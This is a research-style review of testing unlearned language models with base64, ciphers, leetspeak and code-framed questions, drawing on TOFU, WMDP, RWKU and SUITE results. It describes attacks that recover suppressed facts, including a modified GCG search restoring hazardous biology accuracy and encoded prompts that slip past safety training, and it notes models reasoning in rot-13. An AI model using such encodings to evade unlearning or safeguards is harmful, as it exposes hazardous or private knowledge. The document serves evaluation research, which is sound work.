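# Querying unlearned language models through ciphers, base64 and code formats

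## What unlearning changes, and what an encoded question tests

Machine unlearning changes a trained AI model so that it no longer gives chosen knowledge but keeps its other abilities. Most current work concerns large language models, which read and write text in tokens (a token is often a word or part of a word) and store what they have learned in billions of numerical weights. Demand for unlearning arises because European Union privacy law recognises a right to be forgotten, rights holders dispute the use of books and news articles, and some biological or cybersecurity knowledge could help an attacker. Training a new model without the unwanted text would meet these demands, but few developers can afford to do so for each request. Unlearning methods instead adjust the finished model, usually with examples in plain prose.

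Users can rewrite a question in base64, a simple cipher or leetspeak, or pose it as code with a missing value, and a capable model can often still understand it. If the model then gives the fact it was supposed to forget, the unlearning hid the fact rather than deleting it. Researchers have tested similar changes, such as rewording and translation, but there appears to be no published study that systematically tests unlearned models with base64, ciphers and leetspeak.

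### Suppression and removal

An unlearning task normally comes with two collections of text: a forget set, which represents the knowledge to remove, and a retain set, which represents the knowledge to keep. In the strict definition, unlearning succeeds if nobody can statistically distinguish the resulting model from one trained from scratch on everything except the forget set. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve the word "unlearning" for this meaning. Under this definition, a model that refuses every question about a subject may fail, because a model that never saw the forget set would still make reasonable guesses and get some of them partly right.

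Most of the literature defines unlearning more loosely. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (Ye, Zhang and Wu, 2025) states that unlearning aims to "eliminate or suppress" knowledge, which covers two different outcomes. Suppression leaves the knowledge in the weights, but the model does not express it under ordinary questions. If the knowledge is removed from the weights, no question can bring it out.

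Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give removal an exact form. Let Y be the answer to some question, θ the weights after training and U the unlearning procedure. The procedure has fully removed the answer if and only if

$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0$$

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Their example is the founding year of the World Health Organization, which is 1948. Had the true year been 1949, the weights after unlearning should look no different, apart from the random variation of any training run. The definition applies only to answers that nobody could guess from general knowledge.

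Nobody can compute that quantity for a real model, so Deeb and Roger approximated it with an attack. They made a model unlearn a set of facts, retrained it on some of them, and tested it on others that could not be guessed from the first group. With every unlearning method they tried, retraining recovered at least 88% of the model's earlier accuracy on facts it had learned in its original training. The retraining could not have taught the model those answers, so they must still have been in the weights after unlearning. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, adds a level of weakened knowledge between suppression and removal, from which partial recovery may still be possible. It classifies most gradient-based methods as suppression.

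### Four families of method

Gradient ascent runs ordinary training backwards. Training raises the probability of the correct next token; gradient ascent lowers it on the forget set by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GA}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{forget}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

where the last term contains the probability that the model gives answer y to question x. This objective has no floor. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, found that the model keeps drifting after it has lost the answer and ends in gibberish. Their replacement, NPO, compares the model with a frozen copy from before unlearning:

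$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NPO}}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{forget}}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

NPO's loss cannot fall below zero, and it pushes an answer's probability down less as the answer becomes unlikely. With β = 1, an answer at a hundredth of its starting probability gets about 2% of the initial push. As β approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent. In practice, developers add a term that rewards good predictions on the retain set. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) reports that models diverged quickly without one.

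Refusal tuning teaches the model a different reply. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) pairs each forget-set question with one of 100 variants of "I do not know the answer" and minimises the ordinary training loss on those pairs plus the loss on the retain set. A common variant, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the model to prefer a refusal to the true answer. Yoon and colleagues regard refusal tuning as a policy on when to abstain, which fits because the training targets the link between a kind of question and a kind of reply.

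Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, or RMU, acts on activations, the internal vectors that a model computes for each token on the way to its output. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, developed it for hazardous knowledge. As Łucki and colleagues write it, the objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{forget}}\left\|M_\theta(t) - c\,\mathbf{u}\right\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{retain}}\left\|M_\theta(t) - M_{\mathrm{ref}}(t)\right\|^2$$

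averaged over the tokens t of each text. The first term drives activations on forget-set text towards one fixed vector. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes that vector as a random direction u times a chosen scale c. The second term holds activations on other text where they were. Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026), in *Forget What Comes Next*, illustrate the effect with a fictitious author whose father is a florist and whose mother is a game developer. If every token about the family lands on the same vector, the later layers receive the same input for both parents and cannot give them different occupations. Outwardly, RMU models often produce gibberish once the forgotten subject comes up, and particular words can set this off.

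The last family of methods leaves the weights unchanged. Filters and other inference-time methods check or alter the text going into or out of the model; *K-Bench* (2026) lists input corruption, filtering of the model's reasoning and editing of its activations. One such system, Embedding-Corrupted Prompts, uses a small classifier to detect the forgotten subject and then adds noise to the input. Łucki and colleagues do not count it as unlearning, since the original weights still hold everything. A filter suppresses knowledge by design, so no experiment is needed to establish that. It is still unclear whether the classifier recognises the subject when the question is encoded.

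### Three benchmarks

TOFU, a benchmark by Maini and colleagues, consists of 200 fictitious authors with 20 question-answer pairs each, all written by GPT-4. Researchers first fine-tune a model on all 4,000 pairs and then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors (the 1%, 5% and 10% splits). Because the authors are fictitious, the model could have learned about them only from the fine-tuning. A second model, fine-tuned only on the retained authors, serves as a never-trained control because it has not seen the forget set. The benchmark's main score, forget quality, compares the two models. For each question, it computes how probable false answers are relative to a paraphrase of the true one. A statistical test then checks whether the two models' ratios could come from the same distribution, and a high p-value counts as good forgetting.

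This control is TOFU's main advantage, but the facts it tests are artificial and recently learned. Deeb and Roger's results suggest that unlearning looks more robust on facts from a late round of fine-tuning than on facts from the original training, so a good result on TOFU may overstate how well a method works.

WMDP, from Li and colleagues, is a set of four-option multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. The questions test hazardous knowledge only by proxy, because experts chose knowledge close to hazardous material and screened out anything sensitive. Random guessing scores 25%, so an unlearned model should score close to that while keeping its score on general-knowledge tests. There is no retrained model to compare with. Answers are single letters, which are easy to score but show little about what a model would write in its own words.

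*RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) takes 200 famous people as its unlearning targets. It supplies only their names and no forget set, so the developer has to produce training text, for instance by having the original model write about each person. The evaluation has 13,131 probes: 3,268 fill-in-the-blank items, 2,879 direct questions and 6,984 adversarial prompts of nine kinds. *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) reproduces one adversarial prompt, which praises *The Green Mile* and asks who wrote the novel it is based on (Stephen King). Jin and colleagues kept only questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly before any unlearning, so a wrong answer from that model afterwards can't be explained by its never having known the answer. Like WMDP, RWKU has no control model that was never trained on the target information.

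### The encodings

An encoded query is a question that someone has rewritten by a reversible rule. A format shift asks for the same fact in another form, such as a blank to fill or a field in a code object. TOFU contains a question about the genre in which a fictitious author, Carmen Montenegro, writes; the answer is historical fiction. A shortened version looks like this in each form:

| Form | Rule | The question |
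|---|---|---|
| Plain | none | What genre does Carmen Montenegro write in? |
| Base64 | each three bytes become four characters | `V2hhdCBnZW5yZSBkb2VzIENhcm1lbiBNb250ZW5lZ3JvIHdyaXRlIGluPw==` |
| Shift cipher | each letter moves three places on | `Zkdw jhquh grhv Fduphq Prqwhqhjur zulwh lq?` |
| Substitution cipher | A to Z become the letters in keyboard order | `Viqz utfkt rgtl Eqkdtf Dgfztftukg vkozt of?` |
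| Leetspeak | digits replace similar letters | `Wh47 g3nr3 d035 C4rm3n M0n73n3gr0 wr173 1n?` |
| Code framing | a data field lacks its value | `{"author": "Carmen Montenegro", "genre": ___}` |

Base64 is a standard way to represent arbitrary data as ordinary characters. It splits every three bytes (24 bits) into four groups of six bits and writes each group as one of 64 symbols. The three-byte blocks don't necessarily line up with words, so the same name can look different from one sentence to the next. "Carmen" alone becomes `Q2FybWVu`, but in the question above it is spread across `IENhcm1lbiBN`.

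A shift cipher has only 25 possible keys. A substitution cipher can use any of about 4 × 10²⁶ reorderings of the alphabet, so the person asking will usually have to supply the key. Leetspeak has no fixed standard, but it leaves many letters in place, so a human reader can follow it without help. Code framing, unlike the others, leaves the author's name fully legible and changes only the task, from answering a question to completing a record.

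The answer can also be encoded. If the prompt asks for a reply in the same shift cipher, "Historical Fiction" should come out as `Klvwrulfdo Ilfwlrq`. Whether to encode the answer is a separate choice from whether to encode the question, and it matters for methods like gradient ascent that change the probability of particular answer tokens.

### What has to go right

An encoded query can recover an unlearned fact only if four conditions hold. First, the model must decode the text well enough to recognize that the question is about Carmen Montenegro and her genre, an ability that varies greatly between models. Second, the encoded query must avoid triggering the suppression. Where the suppression acts depends on the method: a filter checks the incoming text, RMU distorts activations as the model processes that text, refusal tuning trains the model to refuse a type of question, and gradient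 ascent and NPO lower the probability of the answer itself. Third, the weights must still contain the fact, and the decoded question must be enough to recall it. Fourth, the model must write the answer in a form that someone can read, which is harder if it must also encipher the reply letter by letter.

The chance of an answer is the product of the four, each taken on condition that the earlier ones went well:

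$$P(\text{answer}) = P(\text{decode}) \times P(\text{no suppression}) \times P(\text{recall}) \times P(\text{legible})$$

In a hypothetical example, a model decodes half the encoded questions, its suppression misses 80% of those, it recalls the fact for 90% of the questions that get past suppression, and 70% of the resulting answers are legible. The test then recovers about 25% of the facts, although the weights may hold all of them.

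If an unlearned model fails on a plain question but answers the encoded version correctly, that is strong evidence that unlearning suppressed the fact rather than removed it. Encoding a question adds nothing about its answer, since the base64 line in the table has exactly the same content as the plain sentence, so the fact must have come from the model's weights. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports a case where the same reasoning applies without a cipher. The answer to the TOFU question was the full name of an author born in Kuwait City on a given date. After unlearning, the model largely stopped producing its usual answer sentence. The experimenters then supplied the opening of that sentence, which repeats the question and contains no part of the name, and the model completed it with the right name, scoring 0.9 on their measure of leakage.

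A model can sometimes answer correctly by guessing. There are few literary genres, so a model that has never heard of Carmen Montenegro will sometimes say historical fiction. A single correct answer to such a question is therefore weak evidence that the model retained the fact, and a stronger test is whether its rate of correct answers is well above that of a control model never trained on the facts. Even a high rate is evidence only about the facts the model recovered, and unlearning may have removed others in the same forget set.

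Failure is much weaker evidence, because the model can fail at any step even if the fact was never removed. It may have decoded the base64 incorrectly. The suppression may have blocked the encoded question as well as the plain one. The fact may still be in the weights, but the decoded question may have been too weak a cue to retrieve it. Or the model may have had the answer but made errors writing it in the cipher. All of these failures would receive the same score as actual removal.

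A model can resist an attack and still hold the knowledge it was meant to unlearn, as tests of RMU show. Li and colleagues tested an early version of the method with GCG, an automated search for strings that break a model's safeguards. After 2,500 steps the search had produced only gibberish, whereas it needed fewer than 50 steps to succeed on a model without unlearning, and they took this as a sign of resilience. Łucki and colleagues later modified the search to target RMU. RMU had cut accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 64.4% to 29.9%, and the modified search raised it to 53.9%. When they cancelled the shift that unlearning had introduced into the activations, without changing any weights, accuracy reached 64.7%, which means the knowledge was still in the model when the first search failed.

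The same unlearning methods can also give different results under different prompts. Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, applied four methods to TOFU and tried to recover the forgotten facts. Adversarial prompts in English, such as role-play and multiple choice, elicited leaks in 72.8% to 84.3% of responses, close to the 87.5% for a model without unlearning. Plain questions in seven other languages elicited leaks in 2.95%. Someone who ran only the translated questions would have concluded that the methods worked very well. The exact rates are somewhat uncertain because an automated judge assigned them and a manual check agreed with it in seven cases out of ten, but that could hardly explain a gap this large.

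A tester can narrow down the cause of a failure by asking the base model (the model before unlearning) the same encoded questions. If the base model also cannot answer them, the encoding was too hard and the test did not measure the effect of unlearning. If the base model can answer them, and the unlearned model can still answer encoded questions about the retain set, then problems with decoding the question or writing the answer probably did not cause the failure. The remaining explanations are that the knowledge was removed, that the model can no longer recall it, or that the model suppresses it even when the question is encoded. The encoded test alone cannot distinguish between these.

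## How models read base64 and ciphers, and why stronger models do it better

The best models of 2025 converted most test strings to and from base64 without error, while models with around 8 billion parameters could convert little beyond common words. Unlearning researchers often work with models of about that size, such as Llama 3 8B in RWKU, and these may be unable to read a base64 question.

### Base64, bit by bit

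Computers store each letter of English text as one byte, or eight bits (binary digits). Base64 divides these bits into groups of six, so some groups contain bits from two letters. It writes each group as one of 64 symbols, with A to Z standing for 0 to 25, a to z for 26 to 51, the digits for 52 to 61, and + and / for 62 and 63.

The word "Cat" consists of the bytes 01000011, 01100001 and 01110100. Cut into sixes, these 24 bits become 010000, 110110, 000101 and 110100, or 16, 54, 5 and 52 in ordinary numbers. The table gives Q, 2, F and 0, so "Cat" becomes `Q2F0`. If other letters come first, the cuts fall in different places:

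| Text | Bits in groups of six | Base64 |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 010000 110110 000101 110100 | `Q2F0` |
| aCat | 011000 010100 001101 100001 011101 00(0000) | `YUNhdA==` |
| aaCat | 011000 010110 000101 000011 011000 010111 0100(00) | `YWFDYXQ=` |

The zeros in brackets fill up the last group, and equals signs bring the final block to four symbols.

A word's base64 encoding depends on the neighbouring letters as well as the word's position in the three-byte block. In `YUNhdA==`, which encodes "aCat", the U holds the last two bits of "a" and the first four of "C", so "bCat" becomes `YkNhdA==`. Only `Nhd` stays the same whatever surrounds "Cat" at this position. To recover a single letter, a model has to combine bits from two adjacent symbols, and which bits it needs depends on where the letter falls in the block.

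A shift cipher is much simpler, because each letter depends on only one other letter. With a shift of three, "Cat" becomes `Fdw` wherever it appears in a sentence. Leetspeak changes fewer characters. "Carmen" becomes `C4rm3n`, which keeps four of the six letters. Ciphers and leetspeak don't change the length of the text, while base64 adds about 33%, according to GNU's *base64* documentation. In base64, the question about Carmen Montenegro's genre grows from 43 characters to 60.

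### What tokenization does to encoded text

Before a model reads a text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Common words usually have their own token, but the tokenizer splits rare strings, which make up almost all of an encoded text, into several tokens.

The tokenizer may not split base64 text at the boundaries of its four-symbol blocks, so the model has to work out how each token is spelled and where it sits in its block before it can apply the decoding rule. A shift cipher keeps the spaces and word lengths, but replacing letters one for one doesn't replace tokens one for one, because "Carmen" and `Fduphq` may be split at different points. Enciphered text also takes up more tokens. Fang and Marks (2025), in *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, converted model-written reasoning to rot-13, which shifts each letter 13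 places, and had to cut samples short because they had grown so much.

Leetspeak breaks familiar words into unfamiliar pieces too, but models are fairly good at reconstructing them. In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave three models ordinary test questions split into single characters. Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B lost only 2 to 9 percentage points of accuracy, although Llama-3.2-3B lost 31 to 36. They could read many of the original words from the models' activations, including about 96% of them in Gemma. Accuracy dropped sharply when they subtracted those words from the activations in early layers, but changed little when they did so in late layers. This suggests that the models rebuild the words early and then work from them.

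The letters in that experiment were all correct, so it supports conclusions about leetspeak only by analogy. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) provides slightly closer evidence because it also recovered words from activations when a typo had caused the split. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) found the same two-stage process of joining word pieces in twelve models from eight families, but its method works only for words that have a single token of their own. Names are a harder case because many proper names have no such token, and an unlearning test depends on the model recognising a name.

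### Memory, written steps and examples

A model can decode a question by recalling encodings from its training text, working through the decoding rule in writing, or inferring the rule from examples in the prompt.

Memory helps most with the encodings that are common online. Internet forums use rot-13 to hide spoilers and puzzle solutions, and *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) estimates that it is about 60 times as common as rot-2. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, if they don't come, so be it" from rot-13. It decoded the same sentence from rot-2 as "Well, if there isn't cake, to be it," even though rot-2 shifts each letter by only two places instead of 13.

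Base64 is also common online. Hartmann (2024), in *LLMs Understand Base64*, argues that a model trained to predict text on pages full of base64 does better to learn the conversion rule than to memorise every instance. *Base64Bench*, a 2025 benchmark, offers some support. Claude 3.7 Sonnet perfectly decoded strings of about 130 random characters 58% of the time, and it cannot have memorised those strings whole. Smaller models decoded common words but failed on random strings, as one would expect if they relied on memory alone.

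This evidence does not quite rule out memorisation. Base64 converts every block of three bytes independently, and there are only 238,328 possible blocks of three letters and digits, so a large model could in principle decode a random string from a memorised table of short fragments. For a question in plain English, it hardly matters whether the model uses such a table or a general decoding procedure, because either would work.

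For less common ciphers, models have mostly had to write out the decoding steps. In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) gave GPT-4 seven-letter strings encoded with all 25 possible alphabet shifts. They used only strings that GPT-4's tokenizer splits into exactly two tokens, so that tokenization could not explain the differences. When GPT-4 had to answer immediately, it scored zero at most shifts. When prompted to decode one letter at a time, it averaged 32%. It was nearly perfect on an equivalent task with numbers in place of letters, so arithmetic was not the obstacle.

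GPT-4 made more errors when a shift cipher took more steps to decode. Accuracy fell as the shift grew from 1 to 12 and recovered towards 25, where moving one place forward is the same as moving 25 places back. Sometimes the model mixed up the two directions. Accuracy jumped at 13, the largest distance either way, presumably because GPT-4 had seen so much rot-13 in training. GPT-4 evidently used both memory and written reasoning in the same answers.

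Reasoning models write such steps without being asked. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested an early one, OpenAI's o1-preview. The model decoded shift ciphers with 92% accuracy when the answer was very probable text and 47% when it was very improbable. When the answers were probable, it did about equally well on rot-13 and the rare rot-12, but used many more reasoning tokens on rot-12. When they were less probable, it was also less accurate on rot-12.

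The key to a substitution cipher is new to the model each time, so if the prompt does not state it, the model has to infer it from examples. *ICL CIPHERS* (Fang, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) measured this ability by swapping whole tokens consistently, so that every "school" might become "apple". In a control condition, the replacements were random each time, which left no rule to learn. After 20 examples, Llama 3.1 8B judged whether Amazon reviews were positive with 72.3% accuracy under the consistent cipher and 64.7% under the random one. With 50 examples, the gap widened from 7.6 points to 10.1. The 70B version scored higher in both conditions, but the gap between them was no larger.

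Those gains are real but small, and the task required little decoding, since a model can often classify a review from the few words the cipher leaves unchanged. Answering a question about one author requires nearly complete decoding. The Carmen Montenegro question contains 14 different letters, and the model would have to guess any that the examples didn't cover.

### How well models decode

*CipherBank* (Li, Pei and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of these cipher benchmarks. It has 2,358 problems, made by enciphering 262 texts, with an average length of 134 characters, in nine ways. Each prompt contained three pairs of plain and enciphered text but did not explain the rule, and an answer counted only if every character was right. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the 18 models. Atbash reverses the alphabet, so A becomes Z and B becomes Y. In the Vigenère cipher,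 a keyword sets how far each letter is shifted.

| Model | Rot-13 | Atbash | Vigenère | All nine ciphers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1.15 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 38.17 | 3.05 | 0.76 | 8.82 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.28 | 58.78 | 0.38 | 25.91 |
| o1 | 59.92 | 79.01 | 7.25 | 40.59 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83.21 | 75.19 | 1.91 | 45.14 |

Reasoning models generally did better than chat models, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a chat model, came first overall, and the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview scored only 0.76%. Size alone was not enough either, as Llama-3.1-70B's score shows. An open model with 70 billion weights would have been useless for testing unlearning with these ciphers, at least when the prompt left it to work out the rule.

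*Base64Bench* consists of 1,700 texts of 34 kinds, from common words and error messages to passwords and long random strings. Models had to encode and decode each text without tools or written reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 75.9% exactly right, Claude Sonnet 4 73.7%, and GPT-5, at its lowest reasoning setting, 65.8%. Models began to have some success at about 17 billion weights. Random strings lowered the averages, so they probably understate how well the strong models would read a question. All but the smallest models were good to perfect at encoding common words and technical text.

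Most models decoded base64 better than they encoded it, so a test that puts only the question in base64 is easier than one that also asks for the answer in base64. Models may also refuse the task. The benchmark left out Claude Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 because they refused or set off automatic filters too often. Hartmann noticed that models sometimes replied to encoded questions in base64, or decoded the question without answering it.

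By 2026 even the smaller commercial models could read base64 reliably. *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (Tailor, Pan and colleagues, 2026) includes a control test in which models were told which encoding to look for in a text containing a message as a literal base64 string. Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash recovered 86 or 87 of 87 messages. They did almost as well with hexadecimal, another standard way to write bytes as text, recovering 53 to 55 of 56 messages.

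Ciphers still separated strong models from weak ones in August 2026. In *GardenBench*, Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues (2026) ran a daily test that month that included ten enciphered words, each with its rule stated in the prompt. Some rules were harder than a plain shift, such as one where the shift changes with the letter's position. GPT-5.5 decoded every word, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and two DeepSeek V4 models averaged 99%. GPT-5.4 Mini decoded 11%, and Command R+, a 2024 model, decoded none.

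GPT-5.4 Mini thus read base64 perfectly in one test but failed to decode most single-word ciphers in the other, even though base64 is more complicated. The model's greater familiarity with base64 probably explains much of this. The prompt may also have contributed, since *GardenBench* required the decoded word and nothing else, which discourages a model from writing out steps. Claude Fable 5 got only 15%, but any extra text counted as an error and Anthropic's models often added their reasoning, so its score may reflect failure to follow the format more than failure to decode the ciphers.

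None of these benchmarks covers leetspeak, and there are no comparable figures for it. Models can probably read it more easily than an unfamiliar cipher, since they handle typos and split words well.

### Why small gains in accuracy have large effects

A long question gives a model many chances to make a mistake. If it gets each character right with probability p, and errors are independent, then the chance that a question of n characters survives intact is

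$$P(\text{intact}) = p^{\,n}$$

The table works this out for a seven-letter word, an 80-character question and a text of CipherBank's average length.

| Accuracy per character | 7 characters | 80 characters | 134 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 70% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 99% | 93% | 45% | 26% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 92% | 87% |

When a model's accuracy per character rises from 95% to 99.9%, it looks only slightly better on single letters, but its chance of decoding an 80-character question without error rises from about 2% to 92%, assuming errors are independent. This can make the ability to decode seem to appear suddenly as models improve. For the same reason, a model that can decode single words, as in *GardenBench*, may still fail to read a whole question.

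Running the formula backwards gives a rough estimate of the per-character accuracy behind the CipherBank scores. Llama-3.1-70B's 1.15% on rot-13 corresponds to about 96.7% per character, GPT-4o's 38% to about 99.3%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 83% to nearly 99.9%. These figures are only illustrative, because the texts varied in length, rot-13 leaves digits and spaces unchanged, and a model that failed to infer the rule would have got nearly everything wrong at once.

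Sampling can add further errors. Models usually pick each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. In experiments by Prabhakar and colleagues, GPT-4 scored 30% on rot-13 at temperature 0, where it always takes the most probable token, and 0.33% at temperature 1. Anyone who runs an encoded test at an ordinary chat temperature may be measuring this noise.

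The formula is too pessimistic in one respect, because a question can contain a few errors and still be clear, as in "Whot genre does Carmen Montenegro write in?" In *Base64Bench*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 75.9% to 91.6% when the benchmark accepted answers at least 95% similar to the right one.

Models also correct their own mistakes. Prabhakar and colleagues compared the letters GPT-4 wrote in its steps with its final answer. For 55 of 100 common words in rot-13, GPT-4 got at least one letter wrong in its steps but still gave the right final answer. This happened only 19 times with nonsense strings. At a shift of 4, it happened 34 times with common words and once with nonsense strings. The correction sometimes did harm. At the same shift, GPT-4 worked out every letter of a nonsense string correctly 21 times, but gave a wrong final answer in 14 of those cases.

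Names are especially prone to this kind of damage. In an example from *Embers of Autoregression*, GPT-4 decoded the ciphertext for "Sorry, Annathon writes to our Copyright Users" as "Sorry, Annabeth writes to our Prophetic Users." The output is fluent, but it replaces an unusual name with a more familiar one. Fictitious authors such as those in TOFU often have names that no model would predict. If a model decodes such a name as a more likely one, it will answer a question about somebody else. Context mostly helps the model recover words such as "genre" and "write", which matter less than the name for finding the right fact.

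### Inside the network or on the page

A model that answers an encoded question without first writing it out in plain text must have decoded it in its activations. Writing the question out makes the decoding visible, but it also puts the forgotten name back into the model's context in the form the unlearning was trained on, which may trigger the suppression that the encoding had avoided.

GPT-4 apparently needed to write out the decoded letters to solve unfamiliar letter ciphers. When Prabhakar and colleagues told it to work through the same steps but write an asterisk in place of each decoded letter, accuracy fell back to roughly the level without any steps. The extra tokens gave the model more computation, but this didn't help unless they contained the letters.

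The models in *Base64Bench*, by contrast, wrote only the converted string, so the conversion must have happened inside the network. But they wrote the plain text as they went, so each decoded word could help with the next. Hartmann's examples go further, because chat models given only the base64 for "What is the capital of Finland?" answered the question. This suggests that a network can decode a short, common question well enough to act on it, though a few demonstrations with very easy facts cannot show how far the ability extends.

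Researchers have also looked for decoded words in models' activations. They often use the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer to find the word that layer's activations most resemble. Fang and colleagues used it to find signs that models were recovering the original tokens behind the swapped ones, but they called the trend promising and weak.

Fang and Marks saw a much clearer effect when a model was writing cipher rather than reading it. They fine-tuned a 70B model to reason in rot-13 and answer in English. While it wrote enciphered words, the logit lens showed the English versions in its later layers, most strongly around layer 58. The model seems to have reasoned in English and enciphered the words at the end. The fine-tuning may have favoured this solution because it adjusted only a small part of a model that already reasoned in English. Without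 fine-tuning, Claude 3.5 Haiku could reason legibly in rot-13, but none of the four open models they tried could, even when asked about the capital of Hawaii.

A network can learn to decode entirely internally. *ALICE* (2025) describes one built only to solve substitution ciphers, and reading out its layers in order shows the plain text emerging gradually. General-purpose models have had no such specialized training, and how they read base64 internally is still largely unknown. The *Base64Bench* post suggests this as a research project.

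A tester can influence where the model decodes the question. Telling the model to reply with only the answer keeps the plain question out of the visible output, but a weaker model may then fail to decode it. Letting the model reason first improves decoding but also puts the unlearned name back into plain text. A reasoning model may do this in a hidden chain of thought regardless of the prompt. If an encoded question fails under one of these conditions, the other is worth trying.

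## Why forgetting learned from plain text does not carry over to other forms

Even if a model decodes a base64 question correctly, unlearning may still block the answer. This depends on how well unlearning generalizes beyond its training examples, which are usually few and similar in form.

### What forget sets contain

TOFU's largest forget set has 400 question-answer pairs, all in plain English. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) examined LKF, a benchmark of lesser-known historical facts with 100 forget questions on five topics. Of its 20 questions about the 1986 Challenger shuttle disaster, 18 contain the word "Challenger". WMDP supplies documents such as scientific papers rather than questions. Some methods need question-answer pairs, so Łucki and colleagues had GPT-4 write questions from those documents and paired each hazardous question with one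 of 80 stock refusals.

Pretraining covers trillions of tokens from the internet, including source code and encoded text. TOFU's 400 pairs contain tens of thousands of tokens, none of them encoded. The model has therefore learned to read many forms of text, but unlearning trains it on only plain text.

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) describes the same imbalance in safety training and calls it mismatched generalization. Pretraining gives a model abilities, such as reading base64, that its safety training does not cover, so the model can answer a harmful request in base64 that it would refuse in plain text. The idea applies to unlearning only if the targeted fact is still in the weights.

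Developers can't simply make unlearning broader, because the model must also keep everything else it knows. Peleg and colleagues describe this as an asymmetry, since unlearning has to remove a few facts however a user asks about them and still preserve every other fact.

### Why an update can miss another form

Consider one step of gradient ascent on a question x with the answer y. Let g(x) be the gradient of the answer's log-probability, which gives the direction in which a change to the weights raises it fastest. Gradient ascent moves the weights the opposite way, with step size η. If someone asks the same question in another form, x′, the log-probability of the answer changes by about

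$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x') \approx -\eta\, g(x') \cdot g(x)$$

The dot product on the right is large if both forms depend on the same weights in the same way, and forgetting then carries over. If the dot product is near zero, the model remains about as likely as before to answer the question in the second form.

Suppose the two gradients have equal length and a cosine similarity of 0.1 throughout training. When the probability of the correct answer has fallen from 0.9 to 0.0009 for the plain question, it has only halved, to about 0.45, for the other form. This is a rough estimate because the formula holds only for small steps and the overlap changes during training.

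The usual training objective does not reward forgetting that carries over to other forms. The loss depends only on forget-set and retain-set examples, so an update that blocks the trained wording can achieve as low a loss as one that deletes the fact. The retain term may favour the narrower update, because that update disturbs less of what the model should keep. Ye and colleagues call this dependence on the format of the training examples "form-dependent bias".

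### Direct, reverse and indirect questions

Peleg and colleagues used a benchmark called SUITE to measure how far forgetting spreads. It has 25 facts on each of four topics, including the Challenger disaster. They asked about the facts in three ways. A direct question names the topic, such as how many seconds after liftoff Challenger broke apart. A reverse question gives the answer, 73 seconds, and asks which shuttle it was. An indirect question asks for the number of seconds but mentions only "the disaster of January 1986", so the model has to identify the event.

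The training and test questions were separate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the paraphrases and fill-in-the-blank versions for training, and Gemini 3 Pro wrote different ones for the tests. Indirect questions appeared only in the tests. A fact counted as known if a language model judged that any version of a question had elicited it.

The researchers compared two training sets for the Challenger topic. The narrow set resembled LKF and had 400 examples, all versions of direct questions. The broad set added reverse questions and a wider range of retain examples. The table gives the percentage of facts that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct still revealed after each kind of training. GradDiff is gradient ascent with a retain term. JensUn++, a new method from the same work, trains the model to refuse.

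| Method | Narrow: direct | Narrow: direct or indirect | Narrow: reverse | Broad: direct or indirect | Broad: reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 92 | 92 | 100 | – | – |
| GradDiff | 0 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| NPO | 16 | 28 | 92 | 12 | 0 |
| RMU | 4 | 80 | 100 | 68 | 96 |
| JensUn++ | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

After narrow training, RMU looked almost perfect on direct questions, which drew out only one of the 25 facts. Indirect questions asking for the same answers raised the total to 20. They also gave the model twice as many chances to answer, but that alone would hardly explain a rise from 4% to 80%. More likely, RMU made the model react to the name "Challenger", which the indirect questions leave out.

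NPO did better on indirect questions but failed almost completely on reverse ones. In the narrow set, "Challenger" was part of the question and not the answer, so none of NPO's examples made "Challenger" less likely as an answer. The reverse questions are also weaker evidence of hidden knowledge. Only five shuttles flew in space and two were lost, so a model could often name Challenger without remembering the detail in the question. SUITE has no never-trained control to measure how often that happens.

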